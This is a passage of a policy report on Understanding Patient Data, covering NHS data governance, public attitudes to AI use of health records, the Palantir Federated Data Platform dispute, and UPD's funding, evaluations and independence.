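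King's College London's poll, *use of ai in healthcare*, supports the idea that privacy is only part of the matter. It found that 41% of men and 24% of women were comfortable with the NHS using data that could identify them to train AI. The figures rose only to 49% and 32% when the data could not identify them. The poll also found that 76% wanted official approval for AI tools used in patient care, even if it slowed their adoption, and that majorities wanted advance notice and a chance to opt out of common uses.

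Ministers have since accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The commission published them through the medicines regulator in September 2026, as MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) records. On 15 October, Understanding Patient Data (UPD) published an article on AI-supported clinical tools titled "can England avoid the 'Wild West'?" Approving a tool answers the demand for safety, but it does not by itself decide whether the tool's maker should have had patients' data to build it, a question that UPD's earlier work on fair terms addresses.

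The campaign group medConfidential thinks those terms are already weakening. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that AI lets researchers do far more with NHS data and that some treat this as a reason to disregard patients. Its example is Foresight, a model trained on patient records, whose developers claimed a success that medConfidential says their own preprint does not support. The group does not oppose research, but holds that "the rules are what make the research trustworthy" and that patients' choices "are being worked around rather than honoured". The complaint has force because patients cannot use the National Data Opt-out to refuse AI training on their anonymised data.

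### Palantir and the Federated Data Platform

The sharpest argument about companies is over the Federated Data Platform (FDP), software that connects data held by different NHS organisations. A hospital might use it to see which patients are waiting for surgery and which operating theatres are free. In 2023, NHS England awarded the contract to a group led by Palantir, an American company known for its work for armies and intelligence agencies. Before the award, Nicola Byrne, who succeeded Caldicott as National Data Guardian, used *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) to acknowledge public concern about the programme and advise the NHS on how to respond.

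Portland found 40 articles about Palantir and the platform in the last ten months of 2025 and 203 in the first half of 2026, and 84% of the total were negative. Among people who recalled stories about Palantir, 41% said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they did not. UPD also saw small spikes in actual opt-outs in May and June, and the national opt-out rate rose from 5.62% on 31 May to 5.7% on 23 June.

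Opting out would not achieve what many of these people want. NHS England says the platform supports patients' direct care, so the National Data Opt-out does not apply to its current use. If someone opts out in protest at Palantir, their data stays on the platform but is no longer available for medical research that they may well support.

UPD says it makes no judgement on Palantir. It argues that the public debate mixes up several questions: whether the software works, whether the governance is strong enough, whether the company's values fit those of the NHS, and whether the NHS should depend on American technology at all. Separating them is useful because showing that the software works doesn't settle whether the NHS should depend on American technology. It also lets UPD avoid taking a position on a platform run by NHS England, one of its funders.

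When NHS England awarded the contract, the legal campaign group Foxglove argued that a platform on this scale needed a clear basis in law, and it has continued to campaign against Palantir's role. Sana Ali, a trainee GP in London, worries about "foreign technologies over which UK law has limited reach" and about control of records passing from clinicians to politicians (Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Patients may share the second worry. In a 2023 Health Foundation survey, 69% trusted their GP practice with their data and 34% trusted the national government. These objections are as much about power over the data as about privacy, so stronger encryption would not resolve them.

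Supporters of commercial access point out that the NHS does not make most of the medicines, scanners or software it uses. They argue that if companies cannot learn from British records, they will develop their products with other countries' patients, and the products may suit British patients less well. They defend the FDP on the grounds that Palantir supplies a tool and the NHS decides what happens to the data, much as a hospital controls records kept in any other supplier's system. Portland lists health ministers, NHS digital leaders, clinical researchers and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, among the supporters. NHS England's lead for the platform said in June 2026 that it was "here to stay", though the Palantir contract was under review.

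The argument about medicines is the stronger of the two, because UPD's juries and dialogues found that people will accept commercial research when patients benefit. There is less evidence that they accept Palantir as a supplier. In a YouGov poll of 2,097 adults for the campaign group Eko in July 2026, 76% said it was unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patients' medical data for the NHS. Eko chose that question, but UPD's own poll found only 35% support for working with Palantir.

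UPD's main proposal is to put more of the limits on data use into law. It wants ministers to use the Health Bill before Parliament, and planned changes to the rules on confidential patient information, to define what the NHS may use data for, who is accountable for each decision and how the opt-out works across connected systems. It also wants the law to ban using data for marketing or insurance without consent. Clear limits would meet some of medConfidential's and Foxglove's demands, but the government would still have to decide before March 2027 whether Palantir should keep the contract.

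## Funding, change of host and influence on policy

UPD's first grant covered two years, so by late 2018 its staff had to show the funders that the work was worth continuing. They could not measure changes in public attitudes, because the steering committee had decided that collecting a baseline was not feasible while UPD was being set up. Instead they logged about 100 examples of people using UPD's materials or advice, and gathered comments from 14 outside sources through 11 interviews, two emails and a meeting. UPD called the results "indicative rather than definitive proof".

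### Advice on the opt-out

UPD spent much of its policy time in those two years on the National Data Opt-out. It had seats on the programme's advisory and editorial boards. Nicola Perrin went to meetings with the health minister, Lord O'Shaughnessy, and was often the only observer invited when officials took decisions in private. Rachel Knowles of the Medical Research Council (MRC), one of UPD's funders, said UPD's work as a broker between agencies had supported the "coordinated introduction of the opt-out".

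The evaluation, written by staff, concluded that UPD had influenced policy decisions on the opt-out as well as its wording, but it did not name a decision that the government changed on UPD's advice. There is good evidence that Perrin had access to the people in charge, but much less evidence of what difference she made.

They wrote that UPD had not directly built public confidence, but had made the people who talk to the public more confident about doing so. It had few clinicians in its network and had only partly met its aim of developing advocates. That was a serious gap because Perrin had counted on doctors and nurses to pass its message on to patients.

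Eleven of the 14 sources said UPD's independence was essential to its work, and none thought it should stop.

### Five years of funding, then closure

In 2019 the team considered three ways to continue, according to the *Annual Report 2018-2019* of Understanding Patient Data (UPD). It could become a membership organisation funded by fees, become a consultancy funded by commissions, or stay at Wellcome. Either of the first two would have made UPD dependent on payments from organisations whose use of data it might need to criticise. The funders preferred the third option, which left UPD dependent on Wellcome.

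Wellcome approved five years of core funding in July 2019, and the MRC and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) later joined it as funders. UPD planned a team of up to seven. Natalie Banner succeeded Perrin as its head, and Sir Nick Partridge chaired a new steering group. The group was meant to act as a "critical friend" to UPD and to assure the funders that their money was achieving its purpose.

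The arrangement lasted a little over two years. In late 2020 Wellcome published a new strategy, with programmes on infectious diseases, mental health and the health effects of climate change. Research Professional News reported that many Wellcome staff changed roles as a result and that some took redundancy. According to UPD's *Annual Report 2020-21*, Wellcome decided that UPD did not fit the strategy and chose to withdraw support from the end of 2022. Most of the team moved to other jobs at Wellcome in September 2021. Policy work stopped that November and the steering group disbanded, leaving a few people to finish existing projects and find other organisations to look after the website's materials.

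Wellcome's reason is plausible, because work on patient data could help all three programmes without belonging to any of them. Neither the strategy nor the annual report suggests that UPD had performed badly.

### GPDPR

The closure came during the biggest dispute over patient data since care.data. NHS Digital was planning a new national collection of GP records, General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), to replace an older extraction service that had coped with the pandemic but ran on outdated technology. The Institute for Government (2023) records that campaigners and journalists complained about a lack of transparency and possible use by private companies, and that several groups compared the plan to care.data. A legal challenge sought a pause to give patients more time to opt out. On 8 June 2021 the government delayed the collection's start until 1 September, the first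 of several delays according to medConfidential's *GP Data (for Planning and Research), 2021*.

UPD did not campaign for or against the plan. Banner explained the issues and the public's concerns to journalists at a Science Media Centre briefing, while her colleagues sent questions about the effect on research to the national institute Health Data Research UK. UPD also talked to Foxglove, which was trying to stop the plan until it had better safeguards. In July, after the government had paused GPDPR, NHS Digital asked UPD to join its communications panel. UPD advised NHS Digital to be more open and to connect what it told the public to actual policy decisions.

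That month UPD held a workshop with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Data Institute on the government's draft data strategy. It then wrote to Sajid Javid, the health secretary, with its concerns. It wanted a deeper consultation and a clear account of what would happen to the opt-outs, and it thought the government should show what the NHS gained from data partnerships.

Health policy experts told Research Professional News that closing UPD was the "wrong thing at the wrong time". The timing supports their view, since UPD joined NHS Digital's panel in July and gave up policy work four months later, while the dispute over General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) was unresolved. Wellcome had founded UPD because nobody was responsible for explaining such schemes to the public, and it was now leaving nobody in that role during another scheme. UPD's later reports list GPDPR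 among the attempts to bring GP data together that the authorities abandoned.

### The move to the NHS Confederation

For more than a year, the funders and possible hosts discussed whether to close UPD. In December 2022, the month its funding was due to end, UPD announced that the NHS Confederation would host it. The ABPI, the trade body for drug companies, welcomed the end of "a period of uncertainty" and called UPD a bridge between patients and the people who use their data. ABPI members use patient data themselves, so they had an interest in someone explaining it well.

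Understanding Patient Data relaunched in April 2023 with a staff of three: its head, Nicola Hamilton, who came from the UK Health Security Agency, and two policy and engagement managers, Emma Lagerstedt and Emma Morgan. Peta Foxall, a trustee of the NHS Confederation, chaired a new steering group.

Understanding Patient Data's *Annual Report 2023-24* lists its funding for roughly the next two years. NHS England, which had not been among the original funders, gave the most, at £300,000. Wellcome had stopped hosting UPD but still gave £299,816, nearly a third of the total. The MRC gave £197,879, and the NIHR and the health department together gave £101,937.

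UPD paid the consultancy Eastside People £15,120 to look for other income. Eastside People considered membership fees, corporate sponsorship and selling services, but found few opportunities. It advised UPD to concentrate on its existing funders and to collect better evidence of its impact.

UPD's latest annual report names its host as the NHS Alliance because the NHS Confederation, where UPD was already based, merged with NHS Providers, another membership body for NHS organisations. NHS Providers (2025) confirmed the plan that October, and the legal merger followed on 13 January 2026, according to Healthcare Management's *Name of merged NHS Providers and NHS Confederation body revealed*. The merged body took the new name when it launched in April.

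### The 2024 evaluation

UPD's grant agreements and its contract with NHS England required an evaluation. UPD's *Steering Group Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that the team chose a broad scope "to help support future funding conversations". UPD hired the consultancy Apteligen for £15,588. Apteligen interviewed 17 people, received 40 survey responses, and reviewed publications and website figures.

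This was more independent than the 2018 exercise, but many of those interviewed were close to UPD. They included Perrin and Banner, its two previous heads, and one person each from Wellcome, NHS England and the health department, all of which were funding it. Perhaps the most telling endorsement came from Sam Smith of medConfidential, a campaigner with no obvious reason to flatter an NHS-funded organisation, who called UPD "a vital part of the infrastructure".

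Understanding Patient Data (2024) published Apteligen's report, which contains several examples of influence:

- **Public engagement.** Joe Watts of the health department said a £2 million programme of public discussions about health data might never have happened without UPD's earlier work.
- **The Federated Data Platform.** UPD pressed NHS England to be open about the platform's risks and patients' opt-out rights, and suggested an online portal for questions, which NHS England created. Its informal criticism grew into a "Check and Challenge" group that included civil society organisations.
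- **Wales.** UPD helped the Welsh Government plan public discussions about using health records to invite people into research, and presented the background information to participants.
- **UK Biobank.** UPD's research supported the decision to have researchers analyse data inside a controlled system instead of downloading it.

The UK Biobank example is the most significant because it concerns how an organisation controls its data, while the others are mainly about communication and consultation. There is also little documentation for it. Nobody from UK Biobank is on the list of interviewees, though someone there may have answered the survey.

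Of the 33 people who answered a question about UPD's influence, 81% said it had significantly or somewhat affected their own work or their organisation's. People who find an organisation useful are more likely to fill in a survey about it, so this figure is weak evidence of how widely UPD was known. Apteligen also concluded that UPD saved other organisations money, but none of the interviewees could estimate how much.

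Apteligen found 122 publications that mentioned UPD between 2018 and 2024, nearly half of them from 2020 and 2021. The number fell in 2022 and again in the next two years, and none of the publications cited anything the new team had produced. Apteligen thought that the change of host might explain part of the fall, and that newer work might need more time to appear in the literature.

UPD has since hired Apteligen again to design a way to track its impact regularly. When the steering group discussed this in November 2025, one member thought evidence of influence on policy would be the most valuable measure, and another pointed out that cause and effect are hard to establish. Understanding Patient Data's *Steering Group Meeting Minutes* (2026) do not name either member. UPD's influence is hard to isolate because it often advises privately, alongside other organisations asking for similar things.

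### The 2025 settlement

In October 2024 Hamilton presented the steering group with a five-year plan that assumed an income of about £700,000 a year. All the existing funders intended to continue, some at different levels, and a new one was joining. Their provisional offers were slightly higher than before but "significantly lower than what was originally requested". At the same meeting, Hamilton said she was leaving.

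The final settlement gave Understanding Patient Data (UPD) £3,201,990 over five years from April 2025, or about £640,400 a year. The six funders were Wellcome, the MRC, the NIHR, NHS England, the health department and the Office for Life Sciences. UPD says Apteligen's evaluation helped to secure the funding. Anna Steere became head of UPD, and Angela Coulter took over from Foxall as chair later that year. The website lists a team of four. UPD spent only £511,316 in the first year, mainly because of vacant posts and delayed projects.

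Wellcome's 2019 promise was also for five years. UPD is safer now in that no single funder's change of strategy would remove most of its income. But the other five funders are all public bodies, so a government that stopped supporting UPD could put much of its budget at risk.

### Is UPD independent?

UPD's finances and governance tie it closely to the organisations it assesses. But it says that it makes its own decisions, "guided not by politics, but by research and evidence", and that it speaks for neither its host nor its funders.

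NHS England runs the Federated Data Platform, and the health department is responsible for policy on the opt-out and the Single Patient Record. Of the £511,316 that UPD used in 2025/26, £182,190 was left over from NHS England funding and £275,696 came from the MRC, the NIHR, the health department and the Office for Life Sciences. Public bodies supplied about 90% of this money. The share will vary because UPD draws different amounts from its Wellcome grant each year.

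Steere previously worked on communications and engagement for the health department and NHS England, on programmes including the opt-out, secure data environments and the Federated Data Platform. While an NHS England official, she was one of the outside informants for the 2018 evaluation and praised UPD for "holding the system to account". She knows how these programmes work and whom to call about them, but as UPD's head she may have to criticise decisions she helped to make or explain.

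Funders also sit on the steering group, and held eight of its 19 places in November 2025, according to the attendance and apologies lists (counting two Wellcome employees who share a job as one). The other members included people from the British Medical Association, the patient group use MY data, the National Data Guardian's office and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Two members said they might have conflicts of interest in future discussions, for example over commercial involvement.

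The host has its own interests, because its members include NHS trusts and primary care providers, which hold patient data, and it lobbies ministers on their behalf. In July 2026 The NHS Alliance's *Written evidence to the Health Bill Public Bill Committee* (2026) set out its views on the bill, which UPD also wants to shape. PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) explains that the bill would create the Single Patient Record. Apteligen found that people outside UPD saw its hosting by the NHS Confederation as neither a particular benefit nor a concern, although a move to an NHS body or a government department could have looked like a loss of independence.

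Wellcome also has a conflict of interest. It is putting £100 million into the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), and the government is adding up to £500 million. Wellcome's *National data service will simplify access to health data for research* says approved researchers will have one secure route to data from GPs, hospitals and death records, with identifying information removed. The data will stay in existing secure data environments. Understanding Patient Data (UPD) welcomed the service as "a valuable step" but said its governance would have to meet public expectations about safeguards, openness and involvement in decisions. The statement named Wellcome as a funder of the service but did not mention that Wellcome also funded UPD, which lists its funders elsewhere on its website. medConfidential was more critical and pointed out that the service has funding for only five years.

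UPD does a good deal to let outsiders check on it. It publishes its accounts, both evaluations and two years of steering group minutes. The minutes leave out who made each comment, and the 2024 minutes also omit what each funder offered. UPD has archived many of its articles from before 2023 and will send them on request, so its earlier positions take longer to check.

UPD has also criticised its funders in public. It called NHS England's guidance on data partnerships "a missed opportunity" when NHS England was already funding it. UPD also sent a briefing on the previous government's data protection bill to about 30 members of the House of Lords, one of whom praised the briefing in the chamber. Most of its criticism, however, has been about openness and consultation rather than whether a programme should exist. Such criticism is part of what UPD was set up to provide, but it is also the easiest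 kind for a funder to accept, because NHS England can publish more about a platform without giving it up.

There is no published evidence that a funder has made UPD change or withdraw a finding. The more likely risk is that UPD avoids conclusions that would lose it funding or invitations to private meetings, since it needs both. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Funding from an organisation with no programme to defend would reduce the risk, but Eastside People's search suggests that little is available.

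### From neutral to objective

UPD has described its position in different ways. In 2021, after studying media coverage of health data, it decided to take a "neutral, balanced line on controversial stories". Journalists told the team they valued this during the GPDPR dispute, when the facts were hard to establish. The people Apteligen interviewed three years later also praised UPD's neutrality.

By 2026 Understanding Patient Data held that "objectivity does not mean neutrality" and that it should state clearly what it stands for. One reason it gave was that alarming stories can spread faster than careful explanations.

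UPD's view of patient data has changed less than these descriptions suggest. In 2018 its staff wrote that independence allowed UPD to support using data while insisting that it be used responsibly. The newer statement is more candid about this position. But all six funders also want patient data used more, so UPD shows its independence best when it tells them that a particular use is not good enough.
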